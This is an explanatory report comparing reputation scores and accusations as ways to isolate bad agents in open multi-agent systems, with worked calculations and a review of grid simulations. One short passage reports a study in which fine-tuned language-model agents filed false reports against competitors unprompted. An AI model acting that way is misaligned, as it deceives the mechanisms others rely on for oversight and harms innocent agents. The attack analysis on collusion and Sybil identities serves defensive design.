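# Reputation scores and accusations as ways to isolate malicious agents in open multi-agent systems

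## Open systems, shared reports and isolation

A multi-agent system is a collection of software agents or devices that act on their own and affect one another. It is open when members can join and leave freely and no single party controls them all. File-sharing networks, grids of volunteered computers, markets where programs trade for their owners, and networks of radios that relay each other's messages can all be open multi-agent systems. Some members cheat or break down, and because no owner can inspect and dismiss everyone, the remaining members have to find the bad agents and cut them off themselves. One way to do this is to pool what they have seen, either as a running score for each member (its reputation) or as a charge about a particular act (an accusation).

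### Judging strangers from outside

Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, reduces openness to two features: agents come and go at any time, and they belong to different owners with different aims. As a result, the number of members has no fixed limit, services appear and vanish, and no agent can know everything about its surroundings. *A Threatmodel for Trust-based Systems Consisting of Open, Heterogeneous and Distributed Agents* points out that a grid is closed by comparison if every newcomer must contact a central server and return to it for each later interaction, because the server controls the participants. Some systems fall between open and closed. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments of AI agents by the minimum governance that binds any two of them. One organisation may own every agent,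 several organisations may sign up to common rules, or there may be no common authority, in which case agents must verify strangers or distrust them.

An agent in an open system cannot see inside the others, so it can tell that a result was wrong or that a message never arrived, but not why. Huynh considered modelling other agents' goals and interests but set the idea aside, because agents in an open system differ so much in task and design that a general method looked almost impossible. Agents are left to judge each other by conduct, and Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, describe two ways to learn about it. An agent can deal with the other agent repeatedly or ask those who already have.

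In Huynh's example, a personal agent sent to find a car asks the agents of its owner's friends for ratings of local dealers. It gives extra weight to ratings from friends who know about cars, then draws up a shortlist of dealers it has never dealt with. However, one friend's agent may earn a commission from a dealer, which would give it a reason to lie.

Most research on language-model agents concerns closed groups. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of such systems, covers 44 works. Membership is fixed in 42 of them, and the other two allow only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. Much of the evidence about isolating unfamiliar agents therefore comes from older fields.

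Bad conduct can come from faults, selfishness or malice. In a car pool, a driver whose car will not start on cold mornings is faulty, one who takes lifts every week and never offers any is selfish, and one who lets down the other drivers' tyres is malicious. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) uses purpose to distinguish selfish attackers, who manipulate reputations for their own benefit, from malicious ones, who aim to degrade the reputations of others or disable the reputation system itself.

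The colleague waiting at the kerb cannot tell the three causes apart, because in each case the lift did not come. The cause still affects what happens next. A malicious member may well lie about the other drivers, whereas a fault, such as a car that will not start, does not usually lead to false reports. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, however, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) trained language models on bad advice and insecure code, and some of the resulting agents filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to.

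### Detecting, deciding, isolating

*New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) divides the response to a bad node into three stages: detecting the misbehaviour, deciding whether to remove the node, and carrying out the punishment. In a radio network, a node can detect misbehaviour by overhearing that a neighbour failed to pass on a message. To isolate a bad node so that it can no longer interact with others, every member usually deletes the cryptographic keys it shares with that node. Members can also route traffic around it or blacklist it. Without a central way to cut the node off, it can keep interacting with any member that has not heard about the decision to remove it or ignores that decision.

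Shared reports come between detecting misbehaviour and deciding how to respond. A report is any statement by one agent about another's conduct. Members need reports because the agents that must respond to an act are seldom the ones that saw it. Moore and colleagues observe that ordinary, untrusted nodes are often better placed to notice misbehaviour than a distant base station that has the authority to act on it.

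Reports can also direct surveillance, the observation of agents to catch misbehaviour, which is usually scarce. This use is easy to confuse with treating reports as verdicts. *Comparison of Surveillance Strategies to Identify Undesirable Behaviour in Multi-Agent Systems* (Edenhofer, Stifter et al., 2016) simulates a grid whose agents compute jobs for one another and form communities, each with an elected manager. The manager can watch only a fixed share of the members at a time. Accusations or a low reputation make a member more likely to be observed, but members are excluded only after repeated observed incidents. A false accusation in this grid therefore brings the victim some scrutiny and uses up an inspection that could have caught a real offender.

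In the simplest mechanism that Ye and Steinhardt tested, any report removes its target at once, so one false report is enough to expel an innocent agent. A method that works well for choosing whom to inspect may therefore work badly for choosing whom to isolate, because an agent chosen for inspection is not excluded on the report alone.

### Reputation and accusation

Reputation sums up many reports about an agent, good and bad, over time. In the grid of Edenhofer and colleagues, partners rate each other between −1 and 1 after an interaction, and an agent's reputation is the average of the ratings on file:

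R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

The system caps k, the number of ratings it keeps, so that old conduct eventually stops counting. Other systems add up positive and negative marks, or reduce everything to a yes or no.

An accusation reports that a named agent committed a particular act of misbehaviour, and takes no account of the agent's good conduct. In an average, a long honest record can outweigh one bad rating, whether true or false, but an accusation is considered separately and remains open until someone acts on it, refutes it or lets it lapse. Many systems set a forgiveness window, after which a recorded incident no longer counts. If the window is too short, a slow but persistent offender never accumulates enough incidents to be excluded.

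Systems also tend to keep reputation scores and accusations in different places. Hoffman and colleagues describe some reputation systems with one central keeper, such as the auction site eBay, and others that spread the calculation over the members. In some of these distributed systems, each member works out its own view, so an agent has no single reputation. Accusations often stay closer to where the misbehaviour occurred. In the simulated grid, the community manager holds them, and in the radio networks that Moore and colleagues discuss, a limited set of nodes can vote against any given node.

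Whether a record follows an agent between communities depends on where it is stored. In the grid, an agent that moves to another community leaves its accusations behind, because the new manager doesn't know about them. Its reputation moves with it, so the new manager can monitor a suspect from the start. Reputation has this advantage only because of how the designers stored the two records. Managers could also forward accusations to each other, and a reputation that each community kept to itself would be lost in the move.

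Reputation scores and accusations can be used together. In *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with autonomous language-model agents, the agents began keeping a trust level for each contact after some bad experiences. When one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for small jobs, the community flagged it so that the others did not each have to discover the fraud themselves. Ye and Steinhardt combine the two methods more closely. Their more robust mechanisms still use accusations, but they also estimate each agent's reliability over time and lower the estimate more steeply for repeated misbehaviour, including false reports.

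### Two yardsticks

Time to isolation is how long a bad agent stays active before the others isolate it. Edenhofer and colleagues measure it as residence time, the moment of exclusion minus the moment of joining. Starting the clock at the first bad act instead would give a much shorter time for an agent that behaves well for months to build up its reputation. An agent that is never excluded drops out of the average, so a method that quickly catches one bad agent in ten and misses the other nine will look fast. Edenhofer and colleagues caution that their average means little where exclusions are close to zero. Studies therefore need to report the number of bad agents isolated alongside the average.

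False exclusion is the isolation of an agent that did not misbehave. Because honest agents are usually the majority, even a low rate of false exclusion can remove many of them. If 50 of 1,000 members cheat, a rule that wrongly excludes 2% of the honest ones removes 19 of them. The count also depends on how misbehaviour is defined. Edenhofer and colleagues want to exclude "sloppy" agents, which refuse part of the work offered to them, but the best of these accept nine units in ten, and another designer might prefer to keep them.

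Time to isolation and the number of false exclusions are only useful together, because a rule that expels everybody on arrival isolates offenders immediately and a rule that expels nobody makes no false exclusions. Hoffman and colleagues describe the trade-off for reputation scores. If a score reacts weakly to negative reports, a group of liars can do little damage with it, but a real offender can misbehave for longer. If it reacts strongly, offenders are punished quickly, but false reports can harm honest members more easily.

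### Private evidence and false accusations

A false accusation is one made against an innocent agent, by mistake or on purpose. False accusations are hard to rule out because much of the evidence in these systems convinces only the agent that holds it. Moore and colleagues give the example of a message authentication code, a short tag computed from a message and a secret key that two parties share. If B sends A a tagged message, A knows that B wrote it, because only the two of them have the key and A did not write it. A third agent, C, cannot conclude this, because A could also have produced the tag. A's evidence is even weaker if it only overheard B failing to forward a message, because it then has nothing to show other agents.

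When A accuses B and B denies it, C learns only that one of the two is misbehaving. If C isolates B on A's word, any liar in the system can have any member removed, but if C does nothing, real offenders stay. Moore and colleagues call it foolish to remove a node after a single unsubstantiated claim, and most designs avoid doing so in some way.

The difficulty would disappear if every accusation were verifiable, meaning it came with evidence that any third party could check without trusting the accuser. Two contradictory statements that B signed with its private key would be such evidence. But signatures require computing power and bandwidth that small devices lack, and many offences produce no signed evidence. For example, it is very hard to prove that a node occasionally drops messages on purpose, because messages also get lost for many innocent reasons.

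### Collusion and the Sybil attack

Systems commonly require several accusers instead of proof. This works against a lone liar but encourages bad agents to collude, for example by praising one another or accusing the same victim. Praise is difficult to police because colluders can carry out real transactions among themselves and rate them truthfully. Joint accusations are no easier to police. Hoffman and colleagues note that if a group behaves well except when attacking one victim, an observer may be unable to tell whether the victim deserved it.

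A single party can act as a group of colluders by running many identities to gain extra ratings or votes, which is called a Sybil attack. Douceur (2002) argues in *The Sybil Attack* that no large open system can prevent this without some central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party. A member can test whether two strangers are distinct by setting both a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two computational puzzles in the time that one puzzle takes. But an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as ρ members. If the tests do not all happen at the same time, the attacker can pass them one after another with the same machine and collect as many identities as it wants.

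Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not help, because if q vouchers are enough for admission, q dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of invented ones. This affects any rule that counts identities. Douceur calculates that a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad parties when each can pose as g members. For example, a network that tolerates one bad identity in three tolerates only one bad party in thirty if each bad party runs ten identities.

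Douceur's conditions are strict, so designers usually settle for making identities hard to forge rather than impossible. Moore and colleagues consider only networks where something, perhaps a cost of entry, limits such forgery. Others rely on an authority without saying so, for instance by tying identities to internet addresses, which a central body assigns.

### Whitewashing

When new identities are easy to get, an isolated agent can also undo its isolation by whitewashing, which means leaving and rejoining under a new identity to shed a bad record. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a seller that delivers shoddy goods, leaves as soon as it has the money, and later comes back unscathed. Measurements of time to isolation can miss this entirely because they track identities, so the timing restarts when the same party returns under another name.

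According to Hoffman and colleagues, records that contain only bad conduct are the most vulnerable to agents changing their names, because a newcomer looks exactly like a member with years of good behaviour. A bare list of accusations is a record of this kind. A score earned through good conduct gives an agent something to lose by changing its name, but only if other agents treat newcomers worse than established members.

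*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) calculates the losses that treatment causes. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round and choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. With permanent names, a simple rule can sustain full cooperation: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and defect against anyone who broke it. With free name changes, the rule stops working because a player can defect, get 2, and return under a new name, and others will cooperate with them as a newcomer.

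The remaining option is a system of dues, in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than this one. However, honest newcomers are treated poorly because of the dishonest ones. An entry fee would allow members to trust newcomers from the start, but it would shut out those who cannot afford it. Friedman and Resnick also propose a certificate that gives each person one unchangeable pseudonym per community without revealing who they are. This would address both whitewashing and Sybil attacks, but somebody has to issue the certificates and make sure that nobody gets two for the same community.

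## The same reports counted as a score and as accusations

A reputation score and a list of accusations can start from the same observations, so using one stream of reports for both shows how much of the difference between them comes from how the reports are counted. The agents, reports and cut-offs in this section's example are invented. Each interaction produces one good or bad report, and every bad report also counts as an accusation.

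### Two rules for one stream of reports

The score comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. An agent with r good reports and s bad ones scores

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A newcomer with no reports scores 0.5, and an agent with seven good reports and one bad one scores 0.8. The 1 added to the number of good reports and the 2 added to the total come from treating the agent's chance of behaving well as unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. Each report makes some values more likely and others less likely, which gives a beta distribution. The score is the mean of that distribution, an estimate of the chance that the next interaction will go well.

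Jøsang and Ismail let each agent decide how to use the score. In the example, the other agents isolate any agent whose score falls below 0.5, which happens exactly when its bad reports outnumber its good ones.

The accusation rule isolates an agent after three accusations within its last 50 interactions, even if the other 47 went well. *URSA* (Luo, Kong and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar rule for radio networks. Each node keeps a list of accusers for every node it has heard accused. An accused node is a suspect while it has fewer than k accusers and is convicted once it has k. Entries expire after a set period.

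### How many bad reports each rule needs

A newcomer that always cheats scores 1/3 after its first bad report, so the score rule isolates it immediately, whereas the accusation rule isolates it after three reports.

The order reverses for an agent that behaves well first. The accusation rule still isolates it after three bad reports, but the score takes longer. After 20 good reports and 20 bad ones, the agent scores 21/42, or exactly 0.5, and only the 21st bad report brings it below the threshold. With 200 good reports, it would take 201 bad ones.

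An agent can therefore build up a good score and then use it to cheat. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales first. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

Neither rule in the example would have stopped a first large fraud, since both count a painting and a paperback as one interaction each. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting feedback by the value of the transaction. If 20 small sales each have a weight of 0.1, they add up to only 2 good reports, and a single fraud with a weight of 3 lowers the seller's score below 0.5.

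The two rules also allow very different amounts of steady cheating. If an agent alternates good and bad conduct, starting with good, its score never falls below 0.5, so under the score rule it can cheat in half its interactions indefinitely. Under the accusation rule it can cheat only once in every 25 interactions. In *Monitoring-Based Key Revocation Schemes for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, Hoeper and Gong (2009) anticipate nodes that stay just under an accusation threshold, and suggest lowering it for the next period when this happens.

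### Discounting old reports

Much of the veteran's protection comes from the plain score giving old reports the same weight as new ones. Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. When the n-th report arrives, the i-th report counts only λⁿ⁻ⁱ as much as the new one. This doesn't require storing the whole history, because multiplying the running totals r and s by λ before adding each new report gives the same result.

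With λ = 0.9, the 20 good reports are worth

r = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 8.78

After m bad reports in a row, the good total has shrunk to 8.78 × 0.9ᵐ and the bad total has grown to 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵐ). At m = 5 the totals are about 5.19 good and 4.10 bad, and the agent stays. At m = 6 they are about 4.67 and 4.69, and the score drops just below 0.5. Discounting therefore reduces the number of bad reports needed to bring the score below 0.5 from 21 to six.

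A longer honest record hardly helps any more. The good total can never exceed 10, the sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, so seven bad reports in a row isolate any agent, even one with a thousand good reports. The highest possible score also falls from nearly 1 to 11/12, or about 0.92. However, an agent can still cheat steadily, because repeating two good acts and one bad one keeps its score above 0.5 indefinitely.

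In the simulations in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars* (Mundinger and Le Boudec, 2018), raising the discount factor λ from 0.99 to 0.999 made the estimate vary less around the true rate of good behaviour but take longer to reach it.

Some systems discount by elapsed time instead of by interaction. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service in which AI agents rate tools, data sources and one another, and the weight of a rating halves every three days. In simulations, Cairn detected 95% of the agents that answered correctly at first and then always wrongly before the simulation ended. Once other agents stopped using a detected agent, the evidence against it lost weight, so they gradually began using it again and Cairn had to detect it again. Discounting by interaction avoids this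 problem because an isolated agent has no further interactions, so its record doesn't change.

### Mistaken reports about honest agents

Suppose that 5% of the reports on an honest agent are mistaken, independently of one another. According to Hoeper and Gong, monitoring typically leads to false accusations against 1% to 10% of honest nodes. Their figure is for nodes rather than reports, but it suggests that 5% is a plausible assumption.

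The chance of at least three mistaken accusations in 50 interactions is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ − 1,225 × 0.05² × 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 0.46

where the three subtracted terms are the chances of zero, one and two mistakes. The accusation rule would therefore isolate an honest agent in about 46% of 50-interaction windows. Over 500 interactions, fewer than one honest agent in 400 would survive. The result depends heavily on the error rate: with 1% of reports mistaken the chance per window is about 1.4%, and with 10% it is about 89%.

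The score rule makes nearly all its mistakes early. It isolates 5% of honest agents at their first report but only about 5.3% in total, because the rest build up a surplus of good reports. An honest agent with 20 good reports has practically no risk of being isolated.

With λ = 0.9, discounting older reports catches a corrupted veteran sooner, but it also raises the share of honest newcomers isolated from about 5% to about 10%. For example, a newcomer with one good report followed by one mistaken bad report has discounted totals of 0.9 good and 1 bad, so it is isolated. Without discounting, its score would be exactly 0.5 and it would stay.

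To protect honest newcomers, agents can require a minimum number of reports before acting on a score. If they wait for five, the plain score isolates an honest newcomer only if at least three of the five are mistaken, so it isolates only about 0.1% of them. But a newcomer that always cheats then gets five interactions instead of one, which makes the score slower than the accusation rule even against newcomers.

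A minimum number of reports is needed because the score does not show how much evidence it is based on. A newcomer with no reports and an agent with 20 good and 20 bad reports both score 0.5. Prost (2026) therefore argues in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* for keeping a measure of confidence alongside the score. He uses a formula from earlier work in which uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2), which gives 1 for the newcomer and about 0.05 for the other agent. Acting only when uncertainty is at most 2/7 is the same as waiting for five reports.

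Confidence can also be built into the score, but this doesn't always protect newcomers. Cairn pulls scores based on little evidence towards 0.5, so one rating of zero takes a newcomer to 0.458 instead of 0.333. A threshold of 0.5 would still exclude the newcomer, since the pull never moves a score across 0.5. If the threshold were 0.4, it would take three ratings of zero in quick succession to exclude them.

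Waiting for evidence only works if other agents deal with newcomers in the meantime. In one of Chard and colleagues' simulations, agents sent requests only to peers with a score of at least 0.5 and some minimum confidence. The system then almost stopped detecting peers that always answered wrongly, because agents had stopped dealing with the suspects and so produced no more reports about them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bad agents caught with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.07, compared with 1.00 when agents chose peers at random.

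### Lies and false praise

Both rules count a lie the same as a true report, so removing an honest agent takes as many lies as the bad reports needed to isolate a cheat with the same record. If each liar can report a victim only once, one liar can remove an honest newcomer under the plain score rule, but removing a veteran with 20 good reports takes 21 liars. The accusation rule requires three liars in either case. Without the one-report limit, a single liar could remove any of these agents, which is why Luo and colleagues, and Hoeper and Gong, count each accuser only once.

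Discounting removes much of the veteran's advantage. With λ = 0.9, six liars are enough to isolate the veteran if they report one after another. If a truthful good report arrives between consecutive lies, it takes 14 liars, whereas under the plain score no number would be enough. Under the accusation rule, truthful reports between the lies make no difference as long as the three lies fall within 50 interactions.

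Bad agents can also use false reports to protect each other. Under the plain score, if ten accomplices each praise a newcomer, isolating it takes 11 bad reports instead of one. Praise has no effect under the accusation rule, but a cheat with two accusations can stage fake interactions with its accomplices until the accusations drop out of the 50-interaction window. A window measured in time, like the one in URSA, prevents this.

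Using a score of 0.5 as the cutoff between good and bad agents amounts to taking a majority vote of each agent's raters. When many raters lie or make mistakes, this vote can misclassify more agents than assuming that everybody is good. *Statistical mechanics of reputation systems in autonomous networks* (Manoel and Vicente, 2012) models a network in which bad agents praise each other and denounce good ones, while noise flips some of the ratings. If a fifth of the agents are bad and each agent has three raters, the paper's formula implies that the majority vote misclassifies about 13% of agents when noise flips 5% of ratings, and about 32% when it flips 30%. Assuming that everybody is good would misclassify 20%.

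One defence is to ignore reports that differ too much from what an agent already believes. Mundinger and Le Boudec analyse a node that combines its own observations of a subject with the reports of a liar, who always describes the subject as badly as possible. The subject behaves well 80% of the time, and the node accepts the liar's reports only while its own score for the subject is 0.4 or lower. If fewer than half the observations come from the liar, the score settles near the true value of 0.8. Above half, it can also settle at a false value, such as 0.16 when 80% of observations are lies. The same filter would slow the isolation of a trusted agent that turns bad, because the filter would also reject the first honest warnings about that agent.

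### Making one rule behave like the other

The table compares several versions of the two rules, again for the case where 5% of reports on honest agents are mistaken. Its two middle columns also give the number of lies needed to remove an honest agent.

| Rule | Bad reports in a row to isolate a newcomer | Bad reports in a row to isolate an agent with 20 good reports | Honest newcomers isolated within 50 interactions |
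|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.5 | 1 | 21 | about 5% |
| Score below 0.5, λ = 0.9 | 1 | 6 | about 10% |
| Score below 0.5, at least five reports | 5 | 21 | about 0.1% |
| Score below 0.5, λ = 0.9, at least five reports | 5 | 6 | under 0.5% |
| Three accusations in 50 interactions | 3 | 3 | about 46% |
| Six accusations in 50 interactions | 6 | 6 | about 4% |

The versions of the score differ from each other as much as they differ from the accusation rule. With discounting and a minimum of five reports, the score treats newcomers and veterans almost alike, as accusations do. It isolates a consistent cheat about as fast as a rule of six accusations and makes fewer mistakes, but this comparison favours the score because the cheat in the table cheats in every interaction. The score rule would usually fail to isolate an agent that cheats in one interaction out of four, while the accusation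 rule would isolate it after about 24 interactions.

This difference comes from the threshold and remains even when the two rules have similar memory. With λ = 0.98, the weights of past reports add up to at most 50, which gives the score roughly the same memory as the accusation window. It still takes 15 bad reports to isolate the agent with 20 good ones, because the score falls below 0.5 only when bad reports outweigh good ones. The accusation rule has a much lower limit of three accusations in 50 interactions, or 6%.

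Changing both the score's memory and its threshold makes the two rules identical for established agents. If the score counts only the last 50 reports, an agent with two bad ones scores 49/52, or 0.942, and an agent with three scores 48/52, or 0.923. A threshold of 0.93 therefore isolates exactly the same agents as the accusation rule, including the honest ones. Newcomers need separate treatment because they start at 0.5 and would be isolated before their first interaction. Similar memory limits are common in practice. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes FIRE, a system in which each agent keeps only a fixed number of its latest ratings and gives recent ones more weight.

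A score also behaves more like accusations if bad reports count more than good ones. If each bad report counts as seven, three of them outweigh 20 good reports. But one mistaken report among an honest newcomer's first seven is then enough to isolate it, which happens to about 30% of honest newcomers. Prost favours making reputation easier to lose than to gain, but warns that harsher losses encourage whitewashing.

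An accusation rule can also become more like the score by giving credit for good conduct. For example, the limit on accusations could rise with the number of good reports. A rule that isolates an agent once its accusations outnumber its good reports is equivalent to isolating it when its plain score falls below 0.5. To apply such a rule, members would have to collect good reports too, which is unnecessary in a system based only on accusations.

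How a system stores its reports also affects whether it can correct its mistakes. In URSA, when a node convicts another, it removes the convicted node's name from every list of accusers it keeps. An agent left with fewer than k accusers becomes a suspect again. The running totals r and s don't allow a convicted node's reports to be removed this way, because they don't show who reported what. Cairn keeps a permanent log of individual ratings alongside its scores, so its operators can recalculate a score from the original reports.

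## A computing grid where the two methods were compared directly

The rules in the previous section isolate an agent as soon as the reports about it cross a limit. In 2016, Edenhofer and colleagues compared reputation and accusations in a simulated grid where reports only influenced which agents a manager watched. The two methods performed almost equally when all the agents could join only one community, but reputation did clearly better when there were several.

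### Work units, speedup and ratings

The Trusted Desktop Grid is a simulation of personal computers whose owners lend each other processing power. Each owner has an agent that occasionally receives a job, such as rendering part of a film. A job consists of work units that different machines can process independently. The agent offers these units to agents it trusts and processes any leftovers itself. It also decides which offers from other agents to accept.

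Agents take part because sharing the work is faster. Their benefit is the speedup:

σ = t_self / t_dist

where t_self is the time an agent would need to process all its work alone and t_dist is the time it takes with help. Suppose a job has ten units that take 1,000 ticks each, a tick being one step of the simulation. If ten helpers return everything within 1,250 ticks, the speedup is 10,000/1,250, or 8. An agent that finds no helpers has a speedup of 1 and gains nothing from the grid.

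Freeriders and egoists submit work to other agents without helping in return. Freeriders refuse every offer of work, while egoists accept offers but return fake results. Sloppy agents accept only a fixed share of offers, called their acceptance rate. Among the cooperative agents, altruistic ones accept every offer, and adaptive ones work for partners with a good reputation but may refuse when their own queue is full.

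Agents earn good ratings by working for others and bad ratings by refusing or cancelling. If every acceptance earned 1 and every refusal earned −1, a sloppy agent that accepts nine offers in ten would have a reputation of about 0.8. An agent that accepts half would have about 0, and an altruistic agent would have exactly 1.

### Trust communities and their managers

Agents that have learned to trust each other can form a trust community. According to Klejnowski, Bernard and colleagues in *Trusted Community*, members deal mainly with one another and can drop precautions they would need with strangers, such as sending the same work unit to several machines and comparing the results. The members elect one of their number as manager, who looks for suitable new members, watches the existing ones and excludes those that misbehave. The manager is an ordinary agent with jobs of its own, so the other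 members may take over its computing work in return.

Members earn trust before they enter a community, but they still need watching. Klejnowski and colleagues warn of agents that behave well until they are admitted and then enjoy the community's benefits without working. Edenhofer and colleagues consider it neither possible nor desirable to watch everyone in an open system, so their manager watches only a share S of the members at a time (ten in a community of 100 if S is 10%).

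Each incident the manager observes stays on record for the length of the forgiveness window. In most of the simulations, the manager tolerated two incidents and excluded the member at the third if the first had not expired.

### Five ways to choose whom to watch

Edenhofer, Stifter and colleagues had presented the accusation strategy a year earlier, in *An Accusation-Based Strategy to Handle Undesirable Behaviour in Multi-agent Systems* (2015). An agent can accuse a partner after an incident, such as the partner returning a fake result. The more accusations a member has, the more likely the manager is to watch it.

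Under the reputation strategy, the manager is more likely to watch members whose reputations are low compared with the others'. One way to choose whom to watch is with a roulette wheel that gives members with lower reputations wider slots. The manager then occasionally watches members with good reputations too.

The remaining strategies ignore reports. Under the random strategy, the manager randomly draws a new set of members to watch each time. The lottery strategy also uses random draws, but the manager watches everyone once before it watches anyone again. Under round robin, the manager works through a list of members in order. With nine members, three places and a step of two, it watches members 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, and so on.

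In the long run, these three strategies give every member an equal share of the manager's attention, which would explain why they performed almost identically. Edenhofer and colleagues therefore kept only the random strategy for the comparison with accusations and reputation.

### Results with one community

Each simulation had 100 agents, 30 of them sloppy and 70 altruistic, and lasted 200,000 ticks. The sloppy agents' acceptance rate ranged from 50% to 90%, because a community was unlikely to invite agents with lower rates. The manager usually watched 10% or 30% of the members, but watched 2%, 5% or 8% in some runs. The forgiveness window was 250, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 ticks.

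Edenhofer and colleagues averaged 40 runs for each setting with one community and 10 for each setting with several communities. They counted the exclusions and measured how long the excluded agents had stayed. They present the results in charts rather than tables, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

With one community, accusations and reputation gave very similar results on both measures. Both usually did better than random observation, especially when the manager could watch only a few members. Raising S from 10% to 30% increased exclusions and shortened stays under the random strategy. It made little difference under the reputation strategy, which already focused most of the manager's attention on sloppy agents. The reputation strategy did worse only when S fell to 2%.

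The forgiveness window had a large effect under every strategy. With a window of 250 ticks, the manager excluded hardly any agents. Longer windows improved the results up to about 5,000 ticks, after which the gains levelled off because the manager had already excluded the sloppy agents. The results got worse when the manager tolerated more incidents before excluding an agent, because more incidents then had to fall within the same window.

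The acceptance rate had two opposing effects. Sloppy agents that accepted more work got into the community more often, which left more of them to exclude. But they also refused less often, so the manager was more likely to forgive their first incident before it detected the third. With random observation of 30% of members and a 5,000-tick window, performance began to fall at an acceptance rate of around 70%.

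### Why short windows let offenders stay

A simple calculation shows how the window and the choice of whom to watch work together. The rates in it are invented. Suppose that a sloppy agent refuses work once every 100 ticks on average, at random moments, and that the manager watches it 10% of the time. The manager then sees one refusal every 1,000 ticks on average. The number it sees in one window follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. If the average count per window is m, the chance of seeing at least three refusals is

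1 − e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2)

A 250-tick window has m = 0.25, which gives a chance of 0.2%. It rises to 8% for 1,000 ticks and 88% for 5,000 ticks.

Reports help by directing the manager's attention. If the manager can watch ten of 100 members at a time and watches only the 30 sloppy ones, it watches each of them a third of the time. Its chance of observing three refusals in a single 1,000-tick window then rises from 8% under random observation to 65%. The table gives the chances for both ways of observing.

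| Forgiveness window | S = 10%, random | S = 10%, sloppy agents only | S = 2%, random | S = 2%, sloppy agents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ticks | 0.2% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 ticks | 8% | 65% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 5,000 ticks | 88% | over 99.9% | 8% | 65% |
| 10,000 ticks | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 32% | 96% |

Lengthening the window achieves little once it is long enough to hold three observed refusals. Time to isolation then depends on how often the manager sees a refusal. With S at 10%, the third observed refusal comes after 3,000 ticks on average if the manager observes agents at random, and after 900 ticks if it watches only sloppy agents. With S at 2%, it takes 4,500 ticks even if the manager watches only sloppy agents, so good reports cannot fully make up for a lack of surveillance.

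These probabilities are for a single window, but an offender can be caught in any of the many windows in a 200,000-tick run. At one refusal per 100 ticks, the manager would almost certainly exclude the agent at some point, even with a 250-tick window. The simulations had hardly any exclusions with that window, so refusals were probably rarer than that.

*Decentralised trust-management inspired by ant pheromones* (Edenhofer, Tomforde and colleagues, 2017) gives 750 to 1,000 ticks as the time needed to process a work unit in the grid. If an agent refused work once every 1,000 ticks and the manager watched it 10% of the time, its chance of exclusion during the whole run would be under 1% with a 250-tick window. It would be about 8% with a 1,000-tick window and roughly 70% with a 5,000-tick window, which is closer to the pattern in the simulations.

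### Several communities

With one community, an excluded agent stayed on a blacklist until the end of the run. When there were several, it could still join any community that had not excluded it, so the number of exclusions rose as different communities excluded the same agent in turn. Reputation now led to more exclusions and shorter stays than accusations did, and its advantage was greatest for sloppy agents with high acceptance rates.

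Edenhofer and colleagues attribute the advantage to what the new manager knows: an arriving agent's reputation, but not its old accusations.

This explanation fits the larger advantage at high acceptance rates. A newcomer that refuses half its offers soon collects new accusations, but one that refuses only a tenth takes about five times as long to collect as many. During that time, the manager has little reason to watch it under the accusation strategy. The explanation also fits the similar results with one community, where agents can't leave their records behind by moving.

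The evidence is still indirect, because Edenhofer and colleagues tested neither portable accusations nor a purely local reputation. Either test would have separated the effect of the type of report from the effect of where the system keeps it. They also did not show results for the random strategy with several communities, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of accusations over random observation remained in that setting.

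For an agent with a bad record, changing community had much the same effect as whitewashing but did not require a new identity. A portable record prevents this, but it also carries mistaken and malicious reports. A false rating continues to lower the victim's reputation in the next community, whereas a false accusation that stays with one manager loses its effect when the victim moves. The simulations contained no false ratings, so the reputation method benefited from portability without this drawback.

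### What the comparison left out

The bad agents in the comparison at worst refused work. None returned fake results, lied about others or coordinated with each other. The research group knew about such attacks. *A Threatmodel for Trust-based Systems Consisting of Open, Heterogeneous and Distributed Agents*, published the same year, lists false negative ratings, false positive ratings by colluders, accusations of norm violations, and new identities without a history. It also includes dishonest managers, who might exclude individual members or dissolve a community.

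False accusations would have weakened the accusation strategy even though they could not exclude anyone directly. If liars accused each altruistic agent as often as others accused each sloppy one, the manager would watch both kinds equally again. In the example above, the chance of three observed refusals in a 1,000-tick window would fall from 65% back to 8%. With even more false accusations, the manager would watch sloppy agents less than under random observation. Liars could distort the reputation strategy in the same way by giving honest agents bad ratings.

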